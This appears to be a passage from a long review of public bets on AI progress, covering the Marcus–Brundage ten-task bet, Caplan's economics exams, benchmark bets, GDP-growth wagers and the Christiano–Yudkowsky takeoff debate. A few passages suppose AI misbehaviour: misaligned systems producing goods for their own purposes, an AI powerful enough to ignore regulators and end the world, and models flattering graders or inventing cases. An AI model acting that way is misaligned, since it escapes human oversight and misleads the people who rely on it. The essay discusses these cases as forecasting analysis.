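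Because a judge cannot easily check whether a machine is resourceful, Marcus added five predictions, adapted from a text he had written with Ernest Davis. He predicted that AI in 2029 would not be able to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, or turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that software can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of the five, because Marcus thought one or two successes would not show that it was general. Others matched Marcus's $100,000, and the stake had reached $500,000 by the time Fortune (2022) covered the offer in June.

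In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took this to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and he listed 14 candidates. Eleven were things ordinary people do, and the other three were things only some of the most skilled people ever manage: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.

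Half of the 14 tasks from 2024 were physical, such as riding a mountain bike through a forest or babysitting in an unfamiliar home. Marcus and Brundage dropped all of these, and the cooking task from 2022, because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Brundage had also paid less attention to robotics. A reader of Marcus's blog had similarly objected to the cooking task, saying that AGI might arrive before any robot dexterous enough to cook. The ten tasks in the bet are the seven remaining from 2024 and three from 2022.

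Several readers complained that the list requires much more than AGI. One told Marcus and Brundage that the books, screenplays and discoveries come close to requiring superintelligence, and that Marcus had probably got favorable terms. The list's history supports this complaint, because Marcus first used those three tasks to dispute a claim that AI would surpass every human, which is much stronger than saying AI can do what people in general can do.

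### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. They do not label the tasks one by one, but the order of their list suggests these levels:

| Level | Task | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | 2022 and 2024 |
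| Ordinary adult | Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 2022 |
| Ordinary adult | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | 2024 |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | 2024 |
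| Expert | Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | 2022 |
| Exceptional human | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | 2024 |
| Exceptional human | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | 2024 |
| Exceptional human | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | 2024 |
| Exceptional human | Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can verify | 2022 |

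The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement.

Marcus and Brundage later amended two of the tasks. The biographies and obituaries must now match *New York Times* obituaries in length and quality. This makes the task clearer but also harder, since few ordinary adults could write to that standard.

The other amendment eased the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed his concerns about it with Davis. A published proof usually relies on earlier theorems, which must also be in formal language before software can check the proof, so converting a short paper could mean first converting hundreds of pages of older work. The amended test uses only proofs that rely on material already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that require reading at most N further pages, where N is still "TBA". An AI passes if it converts 20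 out of 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics.

If a system gets each paper right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of the perfect score needed to pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 90% chance, it would have to get each paper right about 99.5% of the time. None of the other nine tasks has a numerical pass mark. One reader objected that a single legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke, and that the bet seemed open to cherry-picking.

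### What the judges can decide

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement. The panel can consult anyone it likes and take months to decide. It also has broad discretion over what counts as success, and even the easier tasks will require that discretion. For example, one reader described a holiday argument in which people who had seen *The Sound of Music* more than five times could not agree on how much of a Nazi sympathizer the Baroness is supposed to be. Marcus replied that if he were a judge, he would accept an answer that called the question hard and gave considerations on each side.

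The judges are supposed to ask whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the terms put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. AI should not fail a task merely because nobody has built a system for it. Nobody is likely to spend up to $10 million on computing to settle a bet worth $22,000, so for some tasks the judges may have to estimate what a well-funded attempt would have achieved. This helps Brundage, who does not need a public demonstration of every task, but also makes the outcome depend more on who the judges are.

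The terms also limit how specialised the systems can be. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that his 2022 offer to Musk required a single system to do all the tasks that counted. The bet with Brundage is more lenient and allows some tailoring for each task, on the grounds that nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. But ten completely separate systems would not count, and neither would a bespoke system built at great expense for one task. The terms leave open whether three or five systems would be acceptable. The judges can also rule on how general the successful systems are.

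### What the odds require

Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. To see how much confidence that requires in each task, suppose that AI has the same chance q of managing any one of them and that the results are independent. The chance of at least eight successes is then

45q⁸(1 − q)² + 10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰

where 45 is the number of ways to pick the two tasks that fail. This equals 91% when q is about 89%. In practice the results would not be independent, because one advance in AI could help with several tasks. But if all ten succeeded or failed together, Brundage would need 91% on each, which is nearly the same.

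The assumption that the tasks are equally hard matters much more. Suppose AI is certain to manage the first six tasks and the proofs. Brundage then needs one of the other three, which are the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. If these are independent and equally likely, he breaks even when each has a chance of about 55%. If AI fails one of the seven easier tasks, he needs two of the three harder ones, and the break-even chance for each rises to 81%. If it fails two, he needs all three, and the chance rises to 97%.

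The outcome of the bet therefore depends mostly on three tasks that few humans can do. One reader offered to take Marcus's side even if AI had to complete only six or seven of the ten tasks. With a threshold of seven, however, Brundage could have won without AI producing a great book, screenplay or discovery.

Brundage could also be right about AI and still lose the bet. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, but an AI could fit that description while writing mediocre novels.

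Marcus could accept these odds even if he thought he would probably lose. If he gave Brundage an 80% chance of winning, his side's expected gain would still be 0.2 × $20,000 − 0.8 × $2,000 = $2,400. This is why the two men asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Neither man can make money from the bet, since the loser pays a charity. Both have pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity of his own choice. The outcome therefore affects who chooses the recipients but not how much each man gives.

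This pledge reduces the stakes without changing the break-even probability. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar does half as much good at a charity Marcus would choose as at one he would choose himself. Compared with each man giving to his own favorite, losing then costs Brundage the equivalent of $10,000 and winning gains him the equivalent of $1,000, so the ratio is still ten to one. If he thought the two charities equally good, only his reputation would be at stake. Marcus and Brundage say the bet is meant to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, and the pledge fits that purpose. But it also makes Brundage's $20,000 weaker evidence of confidence than it would be if he could otherwise keep the money.

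### The count so far

Early forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At those odds, a fair bet would have had him risk about $410 against Marcus's $2,000. Forecasters on the site were not especially doubtful about AI, and on related questions they gave a 99% chance that it could answer questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it could convert arbitrary proofs. They could expect AI to master the easier tasks, perhaps a little after the deadline, and still expect Brundage to lose without contradicting themselves.

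In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus forecast that AI would solve at most four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast correct, on the basis that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not four of the ten.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks solved was "approximately zero". His first example of what machines still struggle with was avoiding fabrication. This suggests that he reads the tasks strictly, so an AI that usually summarises films correctly but sometimes invents a scene has not solved the film task. That reading is defensible for the tasks that demand reliability or forbid fabrication. But Marcus has a stake in the count, and he made it before some of the year's strongest evidence appeared.

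Days later, Marcus publicly cited the ten tasks in reply to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, who had said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that Huang gave no definition or test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It includes the ten tasks among the proposed tests. It also warns against crediting one model with what several models have done. The judges will need similar caution because of the bet's limit on separate systems.

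### Where the wording leaves a choice

The proof task is probably the closest to a clear success. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, one of OpenAI's internal models produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Litt, whose concerns led to the amended task, has conceded a separate bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

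None of this is strictly the test in the bet. Alpöge released the Riemann proof directly in Lean, so it does not show an AI converting a paper written in English. The Navier–Stokes formalisation is closer, but it is one proof, not 20 from different areas. A strict judge would want the full test, which would first require someone to choose N, but a judge who asked only whether a well-funded team could pass would probably say yes.

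The video game task has similar evidence. The ARC Prize organisation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzle games in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its earlier reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The adapter looks like the kind of modest tailoring that the bet permits, so the higher score seems fairer to use.

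But the task covers "almost any new video game". Large commercial games may need quick reactions, movement through a three-dimensional world and many hours of play, and small puzzle games do not test all of these. A judge could reasonably give more weight to how quickly the model learns unfamiliar rules, or to how few types of game it has faced. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a system is AGI.

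The coding task specifies 10,000 lines, but that much code can be easy or hard to write. One reader of the bet noted that a compiler or an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that some programming languages fit far more logic into each line than others. An earlier reader had asked whether the AI must write all the code in one go. "Bug-free" is also difficult to apply. Even expert programmers' working programs of this length nearly always contain some bugs, so if the judges take the phrase literally, the AI has to do better than the experts it is supposed to match.

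The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof do not settle this either, because a proof checker can confirm that every step is valid, while most software has no equivalent check. A mathematician also directed the proof, whereas the task involves a non-expert describing a program they want. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out at a computer's command line. The benchmark does not test whether a model can write bug-free programs of 10,000 lines, but the score is a reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra could do so reliably.

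Whether AI has completed the discovery task depends mainly on how much the humans contributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it required months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that AI could not have done it alone. If so, the result fails the requirement of little or no human involvement and may also exceed the limit of ten person-weeks of effort. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could be a better candidate, but the judges would need to know how much its researchers steered the model and how much the computing cost.

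The judges would then have to decide whether a proof can be a "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. If the phrase means important, solving one of the most famous problems in the field should qualify. If a discovery has to change how other scientists think, solving a known problem may not be enough, and Marcus says the Riemann proof has not yet produced any new techniques or concepts. Brundage needs at least one of the three hardest tasks, so the judges' interpretation could decide the bet.

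There is less evidence about his other two chances, the books and the screenplays. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of predictions about AI, considers whether AI can make story-based games from a one-paragraph prompt. It concludes that a two-hour game as good as the worst ones on sale is probably possible, but a ten-hour game as good as the best is not. Prize-winning novels are a different form, but the gap between passable and excellent is likely to matter there too.

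The terms include no test for whether a book is Pulitzer-caliber. One reader suggested a blind test, in which judges read unfamiliar books by humans and by AI, and the AI passes if they place one of its books alongside the prize-winners. This would keep the judges from marking a book up or down because they know AI wrote it, but they would still have to decide how many books to read and whether one excellent book among many failures is enough.

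## Bets on exams, benchmarks and economic growth

The judges of Marcus and Brundage's bet may have to decide whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. Other bettors have preferred exam grades, benchmark scores and economic statistics, which require less judgment, but these may not measure what the two sides disagree about.

### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm his labor economics students had taken the previous autumn. Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan suspected that enthusiasts had been showing him only the best output. Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that this reaction surprised him, because the best language software had been pitiful ten years earlier. He challenged Caplan to a bet.

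Under the terms Caplan gives in *AI Bet!*, by 30 January 2029 he must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects, and grade the answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. If it earns at least an A− on five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett can appeal a flawed exam or an unfair grade to Tabarrok, or another economist both bettors accept, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. If the appeals remove more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

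Barnett paid his $500 at the start. Presumably he gets it back along with his winnings if the AI succeeds, since otherwise he could never come out ahead. At 5% interest, $500 would grow to $670 in six years, so he needed about a 67% chance of collecting $1,000 in 2029 to break even, compared with 50% if nobody had paid in advance. Caplan says the terms already compensate Barnett for expected inflation, though he doesn't explain how. Barnett also loses his $500 to Caplan's heirs if death or incapacity prevents either man from complying.

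Caplan relied on a base rate, reckoning that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He later said he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams were a coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five As would be 7/64, or about 11%, so an even-money bet looked excellent to him.

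OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers used it to retake the labor economics exam.

| Model | Exam | Grader | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labor economics, 2022 | Caplan | 31/100 | D |
| GPT-4 | Labor economics, 2022 | Caplan | 73/100 | A |
| GPT-4 | Labor economics, 2022 (separate attempt) | Barnett | 66/100 | A |
| GPT-4 | Economic problems and public policies, 2023 | Caplan | 74/90 | A |

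Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, reported "no small dismay" at GPT's score, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. He suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, but knowledgeable friends told him it had not. To check, he tried an exam from a course he had never taught. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, and Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, called it "the real deal".

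Caplan admitted that base rates had "clearly failed me", but he did not concede, and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. If the exams are independent, that corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of an A on each. A few months later, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wrote that Barnett seemed likely to beat him. This was not a concession either, and the bet can run until 2029.

Caplan kept his general doubts about new technology, calling GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule. One of his readers had already argued that someone who always predicts that a new technology will fail will be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

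The grades are less objective than they look. GPT-4 lost marks on the second exam for not saying that the point of a universal basic income experiment is to convince believers that the policy is misguided. One reader objected that Caplan was deducting points for disagreeing with his politics, and another wondered whether future models would do well by flattering the grader. But giving top marks went against Caplan's financial interest, so his top marks are more believable than the same marks from Barnett would be.

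Another reader doubted that the exams matter, since AI's schoolwork overlaps little with the skills people need at work. This is the bet's main weakness as a test of Caplan's broader claim that people overrate AI, because a model could earn an A on every exam he has ever set without having much effect on the economy.

### The Barnett–Besiroglu offer

In April 2022, a year before GPT-4, Barnett himself offered to bet against rapid progress. He and a fellow forecaster, Tamay Besiroglu, were responding to a LessWrong post that claimed a more than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The post urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety, to raise the alarm. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen by a fixed date.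 The odds were even for 1 January 2026 and 3:1 in the pair's favor for 1 January 2030, so a taker of the later bet would risk $3 to win $1.

| Event | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects | Random guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A lab trains one model with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily have achieved this |
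| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no sophisticated intuition |
| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level coding problems in APPS on the first try | Incorrect code could pass the tests |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still probably the right side to bet on |
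| Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over that distance in their lives |

Tomás B. accepted the 2026 version, with $500 at stake on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. To break even on average, Helm-Burger needed at least a 75% chance that two of the events would happen by 2030.

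Some critics objected that a person can give dangerous AI a 30% chance without thinking that any two events on the list are 50% or 75% likely. Barnett answered that the seven events fall well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should expect several of them. The original post's author, who had by then retracted it, gave a counterexample. An AI might become extremely good at writing software, and improve itself, while understanding the physical world hardly better than AI did in 2022, so it would be dangerous even though it couldn't drive a car or wash the dishes.

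Others complained that the two men were conceding too much, because even odds on such events within four years seemed to imply that AGI was close. Barnett disagreed, since he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He put the chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but he and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

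There was also a complaint that the return was low. If Helm-Burger had to set aside his $1,500 until 2030, a win would earn him 33% in nearly eight years, or about 3.8% a year, and stocks might well do better. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, which would reduce this problem.

Barnett's confidence fell after a breakthrough on MATH. He downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises in applying a formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, so it was a poor guide to what larger models could do. He cut his chances of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are exactly the break-even points, so he no longer expected to gain from either bet.

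Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023 and paid, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Barnett did not think he had strictly lost yet. GPT-4's 86.4% average on MMLU, for example, did not show that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. But he thought any win would probably be on a technicality. Traders on a small play-money Manifold market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, at one point gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. They would probably have lost even if they had waited. About three years after the offer, one participant in the debate counted the benchmark and mathematics conditions as met, and only the robot and self-driving car conditions as unmet.

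The benchmarks made the bet easy to judge, but neither man knew how hard they were. Barnett was shocked to find poor reasoning behind almost all of his predictions. He also said he learned mainly that the MATH test was easy, and less that language models were good at mathematics. A person can therefore lose a benchmark bet by misjudging the benchmark as much as by misjudging AI.

Barnett also changed his forecast for AGI, but the size of the change depends on how AGI is defined. His median date moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years if AGI means scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it means radically transforming the human condition. One reader argued that he should now accept the original claim of danger within three to seven years. Barnett declined because he thought regulation or war could still keep very impressive software from transforming the world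 for a long time.

### Betting on the size of the economy

Economic output is closer than exam or benchmark scores to what people mean when they say AI will change everything. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes the writer and AI sceptic Freddie deBoer offering to bet that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029. DeBoer prefers to use unemployment, GDP and wages because people can change what they mean by terms like AGI. Several bettors have agreed on precise economic measures like these.

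| Bet | How the side expecting upheaval wins | Deadline | It risks | To win | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett v. Ted Sanders, 2023 | World output or energy use 30% above its previous peak year | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 in stocks | $4,000 in stocks | 20% |
| Barnett v. Caplan, 2023 | World output 30% above its previous peak year | 1 January 2043 | $500 in stocks | $2,000 in stocks | 20% |
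| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output at least 4 times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho, 2026 | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1,000/(1,000 + 5,000), or one in six. For output to quadruple in 20 years, it must grow by an average of 4^(1/20) − 1, or about 7.2% a year. Growth could also stay at 3% a year until 2039 and then average about 21% for the last five years. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every previous 20-year period.

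Barnett's bets depend on growth in a single year, so he and Karnofsky could get opposite results from the same economy. If output grew by 25% a year from 2035 to 2042, it would become nearly five times as large. Karnofsky would win, but Barnett would lose because no single year reached 30%. If output instead grew by 30% in one year and 3% in all the others, only Barnett would win, because output would reach just 2.3 times its 2024 level or so by 2044.

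### A boom or a collapse

Karnofsky wins if world output either soars or crashes, because he wants the bet to capture the idea that "stuff is going to get extremely crazy". Someone who expects AI to end poverty could take his side, as could someone who expects it to wreck civilisation or hasn't decided which is more likely, so the result is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. The winning conditions don't mention AI, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war cut world output to half its 2024 level.

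Some enormous disasters would not meet the lower threshold. If output grew by 3% a year until 2040, it would then have to fall by about 69% to reach half its 2024 level. If a catastrophe then killed half of humanity and halved output, output would still be about 80% of its 2024 level, and Caplan would win.

A clause cancels the stakes if either man dies or becomes incapacitated. This is an ordinary precaution in a 20-year bet, but it also means that nobody is paid in many of the worst futures. Suppose Karnofsky gives a 10% chance to a boom, 10% to a collapse that kills one of them, and 80% to neither. His total chance of upheaval is 20%, above the break-even point, but he collects only after a boom, so his expected gain is 0.1 × $5,000 − 0.8 × $1,000 = −$300. Unlike a prepaid doom bet, this one doesn't financially reward a pessimist for expecting extinction.

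Caplan decides who has won, though he stands to lose $5,000. Karnofsky has a reason to accept this, because official statistics might miss the changes he expects. His example is misaligned AI systems that produce huge amounts of goods for their own purposes, without humans buying or selling them. Caplan has promised to count such "weird" production, which somebody has to estimate. The wording also helps Karnofsky, who wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output crossed one of the thresholds. Caplan also chose the backup adjudicators, the first of whom is Tabarrok.

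Caplan once wrote on Econlib that he had won all 20 of his settled bets, and he considers long winning streaks near-certain evidence of superior knowledge and judgment. A streak is no evidence that he would rule against himself when judging a bet, so the As he gave GPT-4 are a better reason for Karnofsky to trust him.

### Thirty percent in a year

A dollar is also worth less to the winner if the economy booms. Suppose again that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and that Karnofsky's spending keeps pace with world output. Each dollar he wins if output quadruples is then worth less than half as much to him as it would be if output grew by 3% a year, so his break-even probability rises from 17% to about 31%.

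Caplan and Barnett dealt with this by setting their stakes in shares. The loser will pay what $2,000 or $500 invested on 27 July 2023 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is worth by then. If AI makes those companies far more valuable, Barnett's winnings will grow too.

Barnett expects rapid growth because software is easy to copy. He argues that a workforce of AI systems could expand much faster than humans can raise children, and that the systems could also improve themselves. Caplan replies that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, the worst of them political. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade. Barnett needs only 30% growth to win, not a doubling, though slow permits would be a serious obstacle to that too. One reader suggested that countries that kept their restrictions would lose out to those that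 didn't.

Some modelling has become more favourable to Barnett's view. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a shift towards thinking that explosive growth is possible in a wider range of scenarios, but notes that no single model can capture every bottleneck. Traders on a small play-money Manifold market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, have put the chance before 2043 at 45%, well above the 20% that Barnett needs to break even.

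### The 2026 bet on American growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used X to propose a much larger bet, and the parties settled the terms within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) lists three wagers. The philosopher William MacAskill risks $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' reputations.

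The fast-growth side wins if real US GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. The bettors use an official series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that publishes US GDP figures. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the agency's third estimate, and later revisions do not change the result. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still count only humans.

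Measuring growth from a peak excludes recoveries from a recession. If output fell by 15% and then returned to its old level, it would have grown by almost 18% from its low, though the country would be no richer than before. Measuring output per person could still count a catastrophe as growth. In a far-fetched case, a disaster that killed a fifth of the population but cut output by only a twentieth would raise output per person by about 19%, and the fast-growth side would win.

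Tabarrok sides with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), but thinks neither side is bluffing. A public statistic determines the result, so neither side has to ask its opponent to estimate production in outer space. But the statistic excludes any output that the agency misses, a problem that worried Karnofsky.

A precise threshold can also become useless before a bet's deadline. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) agreed on odds of one in six that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. A crash required at least two of three outcomes: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. A commenter on the post later noted that both AI companies had probably already earned more than their thresholds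 for 2026, which would make a crash under these terms impossible. Investment could still have slumped while customers kept paying for their subscriptions.

Economic growth may come too late to settle the dispute about danger. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett uses growth above 30% a year as his marker of transformative AI, but he thinks AI could be general, highly competent and dangerous well before then. Pessimists who, like Yudkowsky, expect ordinary growth until a sudden end have no reason to take the fast-growth side of any of these bets, though those who agree with Christiano that the economy will speed up first have a good reason to.

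## The search for a bet on takeoff speed

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent several long Discord conversations in the autumn of 2021 looking for a bet. They considered more than a dozen and agreed on none, even though they expect very different things of the last years before a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at Open Philanthropy, joined the conversations and suggested many of the questions. The one bet Christiano and Yudkowsky did make, on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, came out of a separate exchange of comments on LessWrong.

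### Two accounts of the years before the end

Christiano would call a takeoff slow if world output doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and he took the normal rate in 2021 to be 3–4%. When he and Yudkowsky talked on 14 September, Christiano described AI becoming steadily more useful in one field after another. Coding assistants would be bad, then slightly less bad, and would speed up programming a great deal well before the end. Once AI contributed as much to AI research as people do, its impact would take about a year to double, and later doublings would come faster.

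He had two reasons for doubting a sudden leap. First, any AI able to make itself overwhelmingly powerful in a day should have a predecessor, years older, that could have done it in a month, and the predecessor would have got there first. Second, because valuable technologies attract money, he expects investors to have put trillions of dollars into AI by the time it is dangerous. With that many people working on it, someone will already have made the easy improvements.

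Yudkowsky expects world output to stay close to its trend until AI ends the world. He argues that some processes behave quite differently on either side of a threshold. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones but keeps growing if each leads to 1.001, though the two designs hardly differ. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. An AI could likewise have most of the parts of a dangerous AI and still earn very little.

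He also thinks most improvements have little effect on the economy. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the delay. Self-driving cars that cope with 99% of situations are almost worthless on existing roads, and a cheaper way to build houses doesn't help where building them is illegal. Impressive prototypes could therefore pile up for years without raising world output, until one is powerful enough to ignore regulators. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them.

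### An offer to bet on anything

Yudkowsky had said that people like Christiano, who accept arguments for a slow takeoff, get "caught flatfooted" by developments such as AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano thought this was nonsense, so he wanted a bet that would put predictions on the record and prevent anyone from reinterpreting them afterwards.

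When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked on 20 and 21 September, Christiano let Yudkowsky name any quantity or yes-or-no question. Christiano suggested the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, industry sizes and the price of computing. He expected to do better on whatever Yudkowsky chose.

Yudkowsky wanted to bet only where Christiano predicted something narrow or unusual. If Christiano forecast that computing power would stay on trend for three more years, Yudkowsky would forecast the same. Christiano said he would be extrapolating trends everywhere. Yudkowsky answered that any superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) could do that, and that he could ask one and get the same answer. Christiano offered to let him do this, and said he would bet against the superforecasters on machine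 learning. Neither had a list of such forecasts to hand. Another participant, Carl Shulman, pointed to a Metaculus tournament on AI, but the conversation moved on.

Cotra thought that because Yudkowsky had made the doom bet with Caplan, he must disagree with ordinary forecasters about something that would happen before 2030. Yudkowsky said he did not know much about the period before the end, and that claiming to know anything about the future was daring enough.

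They had already come fairly close to a bet on the income from Codex, OpenAI's new coding model. Christiano guessed that this income would soon be something under $10 million a year and would then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might be talked into taking "literally anything else but that". Christiano objected that this would let Yudkowsky win if Codex failed, which would surprise neither of them. He wanted a bet on whether income would rise above some figure, because only a big jump would count against him.

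Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win the bet if income grew smoothly and Yudkowsky should win if it grew in jumps, but he did not know how to measure jumpiness. Each of them also saw a way that using income as the measure could be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers might be slow to adopt a tool even if it suddenly improved, and competition might keep prices low however much value the tool created.

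World growth of 10% a year looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought growth was very likely to reach that rate before the end of the world, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, and they could have written that exclusion into the terms. The larger problem was that if growth never reached 10%, they would not know for certain until the world ended. "You don't get to win until doom", Christiano told him. Yudkowsky could have asked for money in advance, as he did with Caplan, but both men mainly wanted credit with an audience, which nobody could give in advance.

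Several smaller proposals failed more quickly:

| Proposed question | Why no bet followed |
|---|---|
| Will AI keep getting faster at going from weak human to top human ability in a field? | Yudkowsky suspected that both would look up past cases and extend the same trend |
| Will AI pass a demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person? | Each expected his own version of the upheaval to come first, so a pass would have surprised both |
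| Will automated factories build more automated factories? | Christiano expected this only once growth was already explosive, and Yudkowsky only after the end |
| Will Nvidia's shares fall behind those of other AI companies? | Christiano said yes, but Yudkowsky had no forecast of his own |
| Will machine translation let people who share no language converse easily in 2024? | Christiano's middling guess was yes, with little profit in it, and Yudkowsky expected much the same |

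Christiano added a condition to his Nvidia forecast that Yudkowsky could not later claim events had proved him right unless he predicted the opposite. The forecast therefore tested Christiano against the stock market and could not show which of the two men was right.

### A basket of benchmarks

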